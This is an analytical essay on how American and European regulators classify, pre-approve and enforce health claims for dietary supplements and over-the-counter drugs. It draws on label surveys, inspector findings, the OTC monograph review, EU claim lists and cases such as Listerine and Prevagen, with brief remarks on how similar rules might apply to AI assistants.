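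The FDA said a product name should not contain a recognizable part of a disease's name or a word such as "cure" or "treat", so "CircuCure" fails. "Soothing Sleep" could pass if the label makes clear that the product is for occasional sleeplessness and not for insomnia. Many titles of scientific articles also name a disease. A seller may list a relevant article in a bibliography, but printing such a title on the package makes a disease claim.

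Obesity now counts as a disease, though officials in Marmola's day hardly saw it as an illness. Because being overweight doesn't count as a disease, sellers can usually call a supplement an "appetite suppressant".

The distinction may be least convincing for immune claims. The FDA allowed "supports the immune system" because white blood cells do more than fight infection. For example, they clear away old red blood cells. Presumably few people buy supplements for that purpose. Critics on both sides told the agency that they saw no real difference between supporting the immune system and supporting the body's defenses against viruses. Companies also had trouble following the rules for these claims. The FDA cited cold, allergy and immune claims most often in its 1999 objection letters, according to The Tan Sheet's *Dietary Supplement Implied Disease Claims Still Not Suitable*.

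The same words can make a structure/function claim or a disease claim, depending on their context. A claim about healthy blood sugar becomes a disease claim when the label adds "when taking insulin". The seller chooses both the claim and its context on a package, but in a conversation with an AI assistant, the user may supply the context by mentioning insulin before asking what helps to keep blood sugar healthy. A sentence that would be a structure/function claim on a bottle then becomes advice about diabetes, although nobody at the company chose to discuss the disease. This will matter wherever regulators draw a similar line for software, as the FDA does in separating products for healthy living from medical devices.

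### Who decides what a claim means

The FDA and the FTC find implied claims in different ways. The FTC asks what reasonable consumers take from an advertisement, and a claim can count as implied if a significant minority take it that way. In its 1998 proposal, the FDA would similarly have asked whether consumers or health professionals would recognize a symptom as characteristic of a disease. Companies wanted to know how many people had to recognize it and whether they would have to run surveys. The FDA agreed that the test would be hard to apply and replaced it with a more objective one. Officials and companies can now check medical textbooks to see whether a symptom is characteristic of a disease.

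This made the rule easier to follow, but it also let a label comply even if many shoppers misunderstood it. The FDA conceded that some of the claims it allowed might imply disease prevention to some consumers. It did not know how many consumers would read them that way, and for a long time there was little evidence.

Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, tested this with two randomized surveys of a total of 4,403 American adults. In one, 2,239 people each saw one of four labels for the same fish oil. One label had no health claim, and two had structure/function claims, "supports heart health" and "supports cognitive function". The fourth had a claim about disease, "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", which the FDA permits for fish oil if the label also discloses that the evidence is not conclusive. The researchers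 put that disclosure in smaller type on the back. They asked participants how likely the product was to reduce the risk of various diseases.

| Label | Thought fish oil likely or very likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack: everyone | People who did not take fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| No health claim | 53.9% | 43.3% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease" | 60.3% | 51.2% |

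People who read that the product supports heart health were at least as likely to expect protection from heart attacks as people who read a claim about heart disease. The gap of about two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Similarly, "supports cognitive function" raised the share who expected a lower risk of dementia from 39.6% to 47.4%. Neither kind of claim affected beliefs about cancer or osteoporosis, so people were not simply expecting more health benefits of every kind from any label with a claim on it.

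More than half of the respondents believed fish oil benefits the heart even without seeing a claim, so the other survey used an invented supplement, Viadin H. About 40% of those who saw "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function" on the label thought it would lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with a little over 20% of those who saw a claim about the brain. About 34% of those who saw a brain claim thought it would lower the risk of dementia, compared with 18% of those who saw a heart claim.

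The surveys have limits. The respondents had volunteered for an online panel, more than half had a college degree, and at least four in five took supplements. The questions also named the diseases, which may have suggested a connection that a shopper in a hurry would not make. No group saw a Viadin H label without a claim, so that survey compares heart claims only with brain claims. But both surveys assigned the labels at random, so the differences in belief most likely come from the wording. For fish oil, these beliefs are also mostly wrong. As Assadourian and colleagues note, multiple large trials have found that the supplements do not prevent heart attacks and similar events.

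Sellers have good reason to prefer structure/function wording, since it is at least as persuasive and doesn't require them to admit that the evidence is uncertain. In an earlier review of 2,819 fish oil labels, 2,082 made a health claim, according to The Hospitalist. Only 399 of those used the wording about heart disease that the FDA had reviewed, and the rest made only structure/function claims. Ann Marie Navar, a cardiologist who co-wrote the 2025 surveys, told UT Southwestern that structure/function claims "can be vague and misleading".

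### What inspectors found on the shelves

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined how well sellers were meeting their duties. Nobody keeps a full list of the supplements on the American market, so the office could not draw a random sample. It bought 127 products, 67 for immune support and 60 for weight loss. Slightly more than half came from stores in five large cities and the rest from websites. The office sought a variety of products and did not target suspicious labels, but the results strictly apply only to those 127 products. They carried 378 structure/function claims, a median of three per product.

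The inspectors asked for the evidence behind 119 of the products, after dropping eight whose makers were abroad or unreachable. Answering was voluntary, and 66 of 104 manufacturers sent documents, covering 72 products (61%). Of the 1,624 documents, 557 were studies of people, and more than half were background material, such as animal experiments and review articles. Another tenth, including press releases, advertisements and a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper, did not count as evidence of any kind.

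None of the human studies met all four of the FDA's recommendations, which are that evidence should fit the product, reflect all the available research, be of high quality and match the meaning of the claim. A single study can hardly reflect all the available research, so the separate counts are more informative. Only 15% of the studies were randomized, placebo-controlled trials in which neither the participants nor the researchers knew who got the placebo, the kind the FDA considers best. About half involved people unlike the likely customers, such as elderly women with diabetes.

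Only 2% of the studies tested the product itself, although experts in the Bayer case disagreed about whether such testing is necessary. The inspectors did not judge whether the evidence was adequate for any claim, which would have taken a full scientific review. Companies with good evidence presumably had more reason to reply, so the files for the other 47 products may well have been worse.

A third of the human studies were about diseases, although the claims they supported were not supposed to be. The inspectors thought this raised questions about what the claims really implied. The number of disease studies may also reflect that researchers study sick people more often than healthy ones.

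Twenty-six of the products (20%) carried prohibited disease claims, although the study's breakdown by product type adds up to 28. One label offered "a cure for every ailment", another promised defense against heart disease and diabetes, and a third listed cancer and HIV among the conditions that might benefit from "aggressive nutritional support". Unlike borderline cases such as cholesterol, these published examples can be classified without a list of ten criteria. The sellers either did not know the basic rule or did not expect anyone to enforce it.

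Only nine products lacked the disclaimer, but the FDA could find sellers' notices for just 21 of the 127 products. Other sellers may have sent notices, but the agency could not search its scanned letters by keyword, it filed paper copies by date, and some letters had waited almost a year to be scanned. Of the 21 notices, 17 lacked required information, and 11 listed claims that did not match the label. Missing notices were already a problem in 1998, when the FDA estimated that about 22,500 labels carried structure/function claims but had received only about 2,300 notices.

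### Is the line worth having?

An official can usually tell a structure/function claim from a disease claim by reading the label and perhaps consulting a textbook, whereas finding out whether the claim is true may take a panel of scientists. Compliance is also cheap. The FDA expected companies to change the labels of 837 products because of the 2000 rule. Even on pessimistic assumptions, it estimated the direct cost at about $11 million, in an industry with revenues of about $6 billion.

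The distinction also makes the most dangerous claims easier to prosecute. The FDA can treat a supplement sold as a diabetes remedy as an unapproved drug, so the government does not have to prove that the product is useless or, as it did in the Banbar case, that the seller is dishonest.

Another advantage is that regulators can focus advance review on the claims with the highest stakes. A person who takes a useless pill to feel more energetic mostly wastes money. A person who takes one for heart disease may put off a treatment that works, and one who believes a pill prevents cancer may skip screening. Drug companies would also have less reason to pay for trials if a supplement maker could promise the same benefits without them. Sellers can still tell people that calcium builds strong bones without first petitioning the government.

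The main objection is that the line regulates wording, not truth. The FDA acknowledged that a supplement might treat a disease and that the seller still could not say so on the label without review. But a seller can print "supports heart health" on a product that does nothing for the heart, and the evidence the seller is supposed to have may be a term paper. If consumers understand both kinds of claim to promise much the same thing, banning one gives them little protection.

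The rule may even favor claims that are hard to test. Companies told the FDA that they could show whether cranberry extract reduces urinary infections, but not whether it "supports healthy urinary tract functioning". The FDA agreed that some permitted claims use terms without a clear scientific meaning, and that proving a benefit in healthy people might require very large studies. But it said such claims can be tested, since researchers can, for example, measure everyday changes of mood in people who are not depressed. Still, sellers who want to avoid being proved wrong have a reason to keep their claims vague.

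The line therefore seems useful for deciding which claims need review before sale, but it does little to keep the remaining claims truthful, which would require someone to check the evidence for them. In 2012 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek explicit legal authority to review sellers' substantiation, and the FDA replied that it would consider doing so. Assadourian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recommendations to strengthen the agency's authority had not been carried out, partly because evidence that the claims mislead people was lacking. Their own surveys now provide some of that evidence.

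## Does approving claims in advance work better?

Governments have tried several times to keep health claims truthful by having officials check the evidence first. After 1962 the FDA reviewed thousands of drugs already on sale, and then the ingredients of nonprescription drugs. Since 1990, claims that link a food to a disease have also needed its approval. The European Union requires approval for nearly every health claim about food. The reviews that covered a whole market found that much of it lacked good evidence, but they ran years or even decades late.

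### Drugs already on sale

The 1962 amendments required the FDA to review whether drugs it had approved for safety alone were also effective. The FDA began the review in 1966 and hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert panels each took a class of drugs, such as those for pain or rheumatic diseases. The panels' work ended with the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969).

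They assessed more than 3,400 drugs, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The FDA also applied its findings to an even larger number of copies and near copies of those drugs that had come onto the market without approval. When the agency found that a drug lacked substantial evidence for a use on its label, the maker could ask for a hearing, and the drug could stay on sale until the case ended. Some cases have lasted about half a century. The FDA decided one, about tablets combining estrogen and androgen, on May 27, 2026. Five others are still open, including one about amphetamines.

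The panels had also reviewed about 500 over-the-counter (nonprescription) drugs and found only a quarter of them safe and effective for their intended uses. The FDA therefore decided to review all such drugs. It estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 of them, according to *FDA's Approach To Reviewing Over-The-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, But Progress Is Slow* (1982), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

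In 1972 the FDA began to review the active ingredients of these products class by class, rather than one product at a time. It set up 17 panels, each with seven voting experts, to assess the ingredients of antacids, laxatives, painkillers and so on. For each class, it then had to publish three successive versions of a regulation, called a monograph, and respond to comments along the way. A monograph lists the ingredients, doses, uses and warnings that the FDA accepts. A product that complies does not need individual approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* explains.

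The panels examined 731 ingredients with 1,393 uses. Aspirin, for example, was counted once as a painkiller and again as a fever reducer. The panels accepted 31% of the uses as safe and effective, rejected 33%, and had too little evidence to decide on the other 36%. These shares aren't weighted by sales, so the typical purchase may have had better evidence behind it than the typical ingredient.

The first monograph, for antacids, took 28 months, and the FDA expected to finish the whole review by 1977. By 1982 it had completed four of 64 planned regulations and had moved the finishing date to 1990. The panels had taken longer than planned, and in 1979 a court barred the FDA from issuing monographs that let companies keep selling ingredients with insufficient evidence. Public comments also took a lot of work to answer. One staff member spent nearly three years, full time, on 128 sets about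 painkillers.

The review did have effects before the rules were final. GAO found that companies had reformulated two leading pain relievers to remove ingredients with inadequate evidence. Sunscreens began to carry protection ratings. The FDA also asked manufacturers to withdraw more than 700 products containing methapyrilene, a potential carcinogen, and allowed over-the-counter sale of 17 ingredients that had required a prescription.

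However, the procedure also made finished rules hard to correct. FDA officials told GAO in 2020 that the required rulemaking took at least six years. In 2015, two advisory committees recommended removing codeine from the monograph for children's cough and cold drugs, and according to GAO, the agency was still working on the problem in 2018. Congress replaced the process in March 2020 through a pandemic relief law. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (2021) recounts the law's background. For ingredients that the FDA had provisionally accepted, the law declared the unfinished rules final, according to FDLI's *OTC monograph reform legislation is now law* (2020). Even so, the Congressional Research Service says one problem that may remain is the sale of drugs that still lack a final finding.

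### Twelve authorized health claims

Under the 1990 labelling law, the FDA can approve a claim that a nutrient reduces the risk of a disease only if it finds "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts that the publicly available evidence supports the link. The FDA applies the same standard to supplements. A claim that a product treats a disease is still a drug claim, however good the evidence. A federal appeals court accepted this distinction in 2004, when marketers of saw palmetto, a plant extract, wanted to claim that it improved the symptoms of an enlarged prostate.

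The Congressional Research Service counts only twelve authorized health claims. Five concern coronary heart disease and three concern cancer. The others include claims about calcium and vitamin D for osteoporosis, and folate for neural tube defects (birth defects of the brain and spine). Any company can use an authorized claim if its product meets the conditions.

The law gives the FDA 100 days to decide on a petition, so a long queue probably does not explain the small number. The standard is high, and a company that can already print "builds strong bones" may see little reason to seek approval for a claim about osteoporosis. It can even print that structure/function claim on a food with too much fat or sodium to carry an authorized health claim.

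### Pearson and the qualified claim

Supplement sellers challenged the standard as a restriction on free speech. They wanted to claim that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers, that fiber may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer, that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease, and that 0.8 milligrams of folic acid in a supplement prevents neural tube defects better than a lower amount in food. The FDA refused all four claims for lack of significant scientific agreement.

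In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the FDA. The government can ban inherently misleading advertising, but the court considered these claims only potentially misleading. They could mislead shoppers, who could not easily check them and might assume that the government had approved them. A restriction on potentially misleading speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The court agreed that protecting health and preventing deception were substantial interests. But the FDA could have served them with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence is inconclusive, so it had to consider disclaimers before banning the claims. The court left room for an outright ban where the evidence against a claim outweighs the evidence for it.

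The FDA then refused the folic acid claim again, saying the weight of evidence was against it. A district court disagreed in 2001, reasoning that a lack of good evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. This shifted much of the burden of proof to the FDA. Under the 1990 law, a seller had to show that experts agreed with a claim. Now the seller needed only some credible evidence, and the FDA had to show that other evidence outweighed it.

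The result was the qualified health claim, which Congress has never authorized. A company petitions the FDA, and if the agency finds some credible evidence, it sends a letter promising not to enforce the law as long as the label carries a particular disclaimer. A company can say on a yogurt label that eating yogurt regularly may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes if it adds that the FDA has found "limited information supporting this claim". The claim about fish oil and heart disease in the label surveys described earlier is also a qualified health claim.

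Green tea shows how weak the evidence for a permitted claim can be. For breast cancer, the FDA had one positive study that nobody had replicated and two stronger studies that found no association. The seller wanted the label to describe the evidence as credible but limited, while the FDA wanted the label to say that the agency did not agree with the claim. In 2012 a federal court in Connecticut rejected both versions, the seller's because it was misleading and the FDA's because it negated the claim. Labels can now say that green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer, followed by a statement that there is "very little scientific evidence for this claim".

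The principle behind *Pearson* is reasonable, because experts can take years to agree and a shopper may want to know about a promising result in the meantime. But as the FDA describes it, the breast cancer evidence seems to point against the green tea claim, and it is hard to see what useful information the claim gives a shopper. The compromise also depends on people understanding the disclaimer, and the court did not establish that they do.

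### Europe's list

The European Union's Regulation 1924/2006 bans every health claim about food that is not on an official list. It covers advertising as well as labels. It makes no exception for structure/function claims, so companies cannot avoid review by rewording a claim about disease as one about normal health. Even a vague reference to well-being must come with a specific claim from the list.

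A British member of the European Parliament told FoodBev that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had expected about 1,000 claims. National governments sent more than 44,000. The Commission merged these into 4,637 and sent them to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which returned more than 2,000 as vague or incomplete, according to EFSA's *Health claims (art. 13)*. EFSA evaluated 2,758 by June 2011, 331 were withdrawn, and 1,548 about plants ("botanicals") were put on hold.

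EFSA asked whether the data showed that the food caused the benefit. The European Commission should have adopted the list by January 2010 but did not do so until May 2012, in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012). The list contained 222 claims, about 8% of the number evaluated. The true acceptance rate was probably higher, because one claim on the list can represent several that governments submitted. By March 2023 the official register showed 242 authorized claims of this type and 2,014 rejected ones, according to Jukes, a food law specialist at the University of Reading.

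EFSA still applies a demanding test. In October 2026 it rejected a claim that a spinach extract keeps people feeling full for longer. *EFSA rejects Appethyl health claim* (Hancocks, 2026) reports that the company had not shown that feeling full for longer benefits the body. An American supplement maker would not usually need approval for such a claim.

Health claims for botanicals have been on hold since 2010. The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) counts 2,078 of them and reports that the Commission halted the assessment because the necessary studies in people were not available. Most of these claims would presumably have failed if they had been judged like other health claims. Instead, transitional rules let companies keep using many of them, and the auditors concluded that consumers were still seeing claims that no scientific assessment supported.

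A German company, Novel Nutriology, tested how far this tolerance went. It advertised a supplement containing saffron extract, which it called "mood-enhancing", and melon juice extract, which it said reduced stress and fatigue. For the saffron claim, it cited a 30-day study of 50 people who knew what they were taking. The transitional rules required an application before January 19, 2008 for claims about psychological effects. The saffron application was almost a year late, and the company had never applied for the melon claim. A trade association sued. Some German courts had already accepted the argument that a company cannot be expected to obtain approval from officials who have stopped evaluating claims.

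The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025). Companies cannot use a botanical claim until the Commission has examined and listed it, unless the transitional rules protect the claim. The judges did not think this violated the freedom to conduct a business, because a company can still sell the product and health takes precedence over economic interests. The ban applies regardless of administrative delay (Parziale, 2025).

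The ruling protects consumers from new untested claims. But a company that met the 2008 deadline can keep making a claim that nobody has assessed, while a newcomer with a better study must wait for a review that has been suspended for more than fifteen years.

### What happens during the wait

| Review | Size and result | Time taken | Before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs approved for safety only | More than 3,400 drugs, plus copies | Since 1966, with five cases open | The drug stays on sale |
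| US over-the-counter drugs | 1,393 ingredient uses, of which panels accepted 31% | 1972 until Congress replaced the process in 2020 | The product generally stays on sale |
| US authorized health claims | 12 authorized | Legal limit of 100 days per petition | The seller cannot use the claim |
| EU general health claims | 2,758 evaluated, 222 on the first list | 2008 to 2012, with botanicals still waiting | Some older claims continue, new ones cannot start |

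The last column may matter more than the speed of the review. Delay benefits the seller with the weakest evidence if the product stays on sale during the review, which gives that seller a reason to ask for a hearing. If the claim can't be used until it is approved, delay hurts the seller with good evidence and keeps useful information from the public.

Europe's figures suggest that most of the claims a ban keeps off labels lack adequate support. That favors approving claims in advance, but less than the percentages imply. EFSA rejects a claim when the data do not establish it, so a rejected claim may still be true. A single true claim about folate and birth defects could also do the public more good than hundreds of doubtful claims about energy or mood would do harm.

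Approval also does little good if sellers can make nearly the same promise without it, as they do on most American fish oil labels that carry health claims. Europe largely stopped sellers from doing this, but had to examine thousands of claims to do so.

### Why rules for whole classes went further

The over-the-counter review was slow, but reviewing each product would almost certainly have been slower, because there were at least 200,000 products and only 731 ingredients. The evidence that an antacid neutralizes acid is also much the same whichever company sells it.

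Product-by-product cases had another weakness. According to GAO, after the FDA got a court to order a drug off the market, the maker could change the drug and its label slightly and sell it as a different one. A monograph prevents this because it covers the new version too. It also treats competitors alike, whereas a lawsuit may stop one company while its rivals keep selling the same thing. GAO thought the class-wide approach was cheaper, but it had no data on what the alternative would have cost.

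Class-wide rules still need enforcement. The FDA took about three years to identify the antacids that its first monograph covered, and did not know whether it had found them all. The rules may also do little to encourage new products. The 2020 law offered 18 months of exclusive sales for certain innovations, but GAO (2023) found that no company had applied by May 2023.

Officials might similarly set rules for how AI assistants answer a whole class of questions, such as how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. But a monograph can prescribe one label for every buyer, whereas the right answer about a painkiller may depend on whether the user has liver disease or takes other medicines.

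## What does the enforcement record show?

Most American health claims reach the public before any official has reviewed them, and the FTC and the FDA act against only a small fraction of sellers. Their cases can take years, and since 2021 the FTC has had much less power to recover customers' money. It is harder to say how much these limits matter, because one well-chosen case can influence companies that neither agency contacts.

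### How many cases there are

In its December 2022 health guidance, the FTC counted more than 200 cases since 1998 over false or misleading advertising for supplements, foods, nonprescription drugs and other health products, or about eight a year. With roughly 80,000 supplements on sale, that would be about one in 10,000 each year even if every case involved a different supplement. This comparison is crude, since one case can cover a seller's whole range and the FTC gives priority to marketing with a large impact. Still, a small seller could reasonably expect never to hear from the agency.

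The FDA acts more often, but mostly by letter. GAO's *Memory Supplements* (2017) counted its actions on dietary supplements over ten years:

| FDA action, fiscal years 2006–2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning letters | 443 |
| Untitled letters, for less serious violations | 77 |
| Injunctions | 21 |
| Seizures | 9 |
| Mandatory recalls | 1 |
| Total | 551 |

The FDA sends a letter to tell a company that it has found a violation and to give the company a chance to correct it. Many of these letters concerned manufacturing rather than health claims. In the same ten years, the FTC took 78 actions on supplements, about 60% of them over weight-loss products.

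GAO's search for memory supplements gives a better idea of how much goes unpunished. Over two months in 2016, its staff found 490 products and 28 examples of advertising that linked supplements to diseases such as Alzheimer's. GAO gave these examples to the FDA, so the agency did not have to find them itself, and the FDA agreed that 27 appeared to make disease claims. By March 2017 the FDA had sent advisory letters to two firms, which complied, and said it would keep monitoring all the examples. Most of the products appeared on websites styled as reviews or articles, which may have made it harder to hold the seller responsible.

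The FDA office responsible had an annual budget of $5 million and 26 staff at the time, or one employee for about every 3,000 products. It planned to concentrate on immediate dangers to safety. Unlike the FDA, the FTC can make a company hand over its evidence, so the two agencies sometimes agree that the FTC should take a case.

The FDA has recently sent many more warning letters, though probably not mainly about supplements. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) counted 327 from July 1 to December 3, 2025, 73% more than in the same period of 2024, but this total covers everything the agency regulates. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes a surge in letters about advertising mainly to a crackdown on drug advertisements that the FDA announced in September 2025. ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) reports that the agency inspected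 800 supplement plants in fiscal 2025 and sent letters to nearly half, but these were about manufacturing. Epstein Becker Green (2026) found that in the first half of 2026 the FDA was also reviewing claims on major online platforms and social media accounts.

The FDA may struggle to keep this up. GAO reports that the agency has done fewer inspections in recent years, that a new inspector can take two to three years to train, and that its parent department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs in March 2025. Meanwhile, the number of supplements has grown to an estimated 100,000, according to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026).

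### Carter's and Listerine

Carter's Little Liver Pills contained two laxatives and did nothing for the liver. The FTC filed a complaint in 1943. A federal appeals court set aside the agency's first order in 1953 because of how it had run the hearings, and the FTC had to reopen the case. The company lost its last appeal in 1959 and took the word "Liver" out of the name. An FTC order did not bind a company that was still challenging it in court, so the company could keep profiting from the pills under their old name for those sixteen years, even though it eventually lost.

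In the Listerine case, the FTC had to deal with a false claim that people already believed. The mouthwash's maker, which became Warner-Lambert, had advertised it since 1921 as a way to prevent or relieve colds and sore throats. The FTC found in 1975 that it did neither. The usual order, to stop making the claim, would have left millions of people still believing it and the company still profiting from that belief. The FTC therefore ordered Warner-Lambert to include a correction in its next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's worth.

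The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order for corrective advertising in 1977. It accepted that such an order is justified if the old advertisements helped create a false belief that is likely to last after they stop. But it struck out the opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising", because it thought they would humiliate the company without informing anyone. The remaining message was "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity."

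Listerine's corrective advertising worked in part. *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* (1984), a review by William Wilkie, Dennis McNeill and Michael Mazis, reports that the amount of mouthwash people used for colds and sore throats fell by about 40%, but 39% of Listerine users still said they used mouthwash for that purpose. The correction ran for only a year or so, as one sentence in advertisements that otherwise promoted the product, and it had less influence than the half-century of advertising before it.

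The FTC has seldom ordered corrective advertising since, and has sometimes required sellers to write to past customers instead. *Beating the Heat* (Villafranco and Bond, 2009) describes an order against Daniel Chapter One, which sold shark cartilage and herbs as cancer remedies. An FTC judge told the company to inform its buyers by letter that studies did not show the ingredients to be effective against cancer, and to urge them to consult a doctor. A letter reaches buyers who may be relying on the product, but not people who only saw the advertisement and told a friend about it.

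### Prevagen

In 1973, Congress let the FTC ask a federal court for a permanent injunction without first holding its own hearings. The FTC used this route against Prevagen, a memory supplement containing a synthetic version of a jellyfish protein. It still needed almost eight years to stop the claims, even though the new route should have prevented another case like Carter's.

Prevagen's maker, Quincy Bioscience, tested it against a placebo in 218 people. According to the FTC's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2025), Prevagen did not significantly outperform the placebo on any of nine mental tasks. The company's researchers then split the participants into smaller groups and ran dozens more comparisons. A few favored Prevagen, but with that many comparisons, a few probably would by chance. Quincy based its national advertising on the favorable groups, and in one graph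 it left out the placebo results.

Officials had warning years before they sued. In 2012, when some of Quincy's marketing mentioned Alzheimer's disease, the FDA wrote to the company about disease claims. The consumer group Truth in Advertising complained to the FTC in 2015, according to its timeline, *Prevagen*. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued in January 2017. A judge dismissed the suit that September, and an appeals court revived it in 2019. In March 2024 a jury found that all eight claims at issue lacked competent and reliable scientific evidence and tended to deceive, but that only two were materially misleading. Both were about reducing memory problems that come with aging.

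The trial judge banned all eight claims in November 2024. That December, he clarified in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* that the ban applied nationwide. He noted that Quincy had kept using the claims after the trial and even after he had found it liable. Courts can ban statements beyond those that broke the law to prevent further violations, a practice lawyers call "fencing in". But the judge refused New York's request for money, partly because the jury had been so selective and because he saw evidence that the defendants "intended no harm".

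Quincy kept its earnings, and the order gave no refunds to customers, who may have paid as much as $90 a month, according to Truth in Advertising's *NCPW 2025*. Natural Medicines reports that by December 12, 2024, the website had dropped the memory claims and described Prevagen as a supplement "for your brain". The new wording makes no testable claim, but a shopper who has seen the old commercials knows that it refers to memory. Nobody ordered Quincy to correct that belief, although the FTC had required such a correction from Warner-Lambert.

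Both sides appealed. Quincy argues that the ban punishes it for six statements on which the jury "acquitted" it, while New York wants another chance to seek penalties. According to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026), the judges at the February 26, 2026 hearing pressed Quincy on whether it could call the statements acquitted when the jury had found all of them unsupported. Two judges were also concerned that the trial judge had said so little about why he denied New York the money. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The ban has stayed in force during the appeal because two courts refused to suspend it, so Quincy, unlike Carter's, has not gained from the delay.

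### Getting the money back

The FTC originally asked for refunds for Prevagen's customers, but it lost that part of the case in 2021 because of *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a Supreme Court decision about a payday lender.

For decades, lower courts had held that the 1973 power to issue permanent injunctions also let them make a company give up its gains. In 2009, for example, a court ordered the sellers of Coral Calcium and Supreme Greens, which infomercials had promoted for cancer and other diseases, to pay almost $70 million. The court based this figure on their net revenues and, as Villafranco and Bond note, considered their ability to pay irrelevant.

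In *AMG* the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. The section allowed injunctions, which concern future conduct, but did not mention money. Congress had also provided a separate way to recover money, with more protection for defendants, and the justices doubted that it meant to let the FTC bypass those protections. This separate process is much slower, because the FTC must first win a case in its own hearings, including any appeal, and then sue in federal court. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

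This revives part of the problem that let the maker of Banbar escape. The modern test is easier to meet, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have known rather than what the seller believed. Still, a seller with a weak study and a few supportive experts may be able to keep the money even after losing the argument about the science.

The FTC can still settle for money, as it did with TruHeight, and it can seek penalties from a company that breaks an existing order. States can sue under their own laws. But a company with no prior violations now risks much less in an ordinary federal case. Quincy's appeal could reduce the risk further. The company argues that the FTC cannot get even a permanent injunction from a court without also starting its own hearings. The FTC answers that no court has ever accepted this, and that *AMG* itself recognized the power to seek an injunction alone.

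### Acting against many sellers at once

Neither agency can sue thousands of companies, so both have looked for cheaper ways to reach them. One is the sweep, in which officials search for a type of claim, warn the sellers they find and sue a few of them. In 1997 the FTC launched Operation Cure.All with the FDA, state officials and regulators from Canada and Mexico. It targeted supposed treatments for serious diseases such as HIV/AIDS, diabetes and multiple sclerosis. Staff searched the web and emailed the sites they found. When they checked again, a little over a quarter had removed the claims or shut down. That was a good result for so little effort, but most of the sites had ignored the email. The operation also led to at least 18 FTC cases over several years.

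Warning letters seem to have worked better during the COVID-19 pandemic. The FTC's *Health and Fitness Claims* lists many batches, one of which brought the total to 250 letters. The letters typically gave a company 48 hours to reply, and the FTC said that most recipients quickly dropped the claims. Richardson and colleagues count at least 65 letters from the FDA to supplement companies in the first year of the pandemic, but think these reached only a fraction of the illegal marketing.

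These letters had two advantages that most letters lack. COVID-19 was new, so officials could be confident, without studying each product, that nobody had good evidence that a supplement worked against it. Congress also passed a law in December 2020 that let the government seek civil penalties for a first deceptive COVID-19 claim, so a company that ignored a letter risked more than an order to stop.

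In April 2023, the FTC tried to create a similar threat for all health claims by sending notices of penalty offenses to roughly 670 companies. By law, the FTC can seek penalties (up to $50,120 per violation in 2023) from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already found deceptive in a case against somebody else. The notices describe these earlier decisions, so recipients cannot claim ignorance of them. This partly makes up for *AMG*, since the threat applies to a first offense. However, the FTC must still persuade a court that the new claim is close enough to the old cases, which is difficult when the dispute is over how much evidence a particular claim needs. A notice does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing, and a company may decide that the risk is small.

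Another approach is to ask publishers to refuse the advertisements. In 2003 the FTC gave media companies a list of seven weight-loss claims that are always false, such as that a pill causes substantial weight loss no matter how much the user eats. An employee with no scientific training can check an advertisement against the list. FTC staff found that the share of weight-loss advertisements making obviously false claims fell from almost half in 2001 to 15% in 2004, though other changes in those years, including a series of lawsuits, may have contributed. The list also covers only the crudest claims. Checking the claims for Prevagen would have meant analyzing subgroups in a clinical trial, which an advertising department can hardly be expected to do. Truth in Advertising wrote to five large television companies about Prevagen in 2016 and again when the FTC sued, but the commercials continued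 for years.

Britain has gone furthest in automating the search for violations. Its Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body funded by the advertising industry, uses software to collect online advertisements and flag those likely to break its rules. The system processed about 28 million advertisements in 2024, up from 3 million in 2023. Companies changed or withdrew about 34,000 advertisements in 2024 after the authority stepped in, and more than nine-tenths of these cases came from work with the system rather than from complaints. No American agency has come close to that number with letters, although an advertisement is a much smaller unit than a product or a company.

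The software works best where the rule is simple. British law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, so a program can look for advertisements for weight-loss injections without judging whether the injections work. It could probably find the claim "improves memory" just as easily, but somebody would still have to read the study behind the claim to judge whether the evidence supports it.

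Officials can also focus on the few companies that serve many others. Wolff (2024), in *Six Key Takeaways on Dietary Supplement Regulation, 30 Years Post-DSHEA*, reports that the head of the FDA's supplement office favored inspecting contract manufacturers because each regularly makes products for several brands. But the FDA does not know in advance which factory makes which product. A law requiring companies to list their supplements with the agency would help. In 2026, Senator Dick Durbin introduced such a bill for the third time, and it was still in committee in July.

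### Does enforcement deter?

In *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (2017), Anita Rao and Emily Wang found that monthly revenue fell by between 12% and 67% after companies stopped making claims that the FTC had challenged. Losing a claim is therefore a punishment even without a fine. The figures also show how much a false claim can earn while it lasts.

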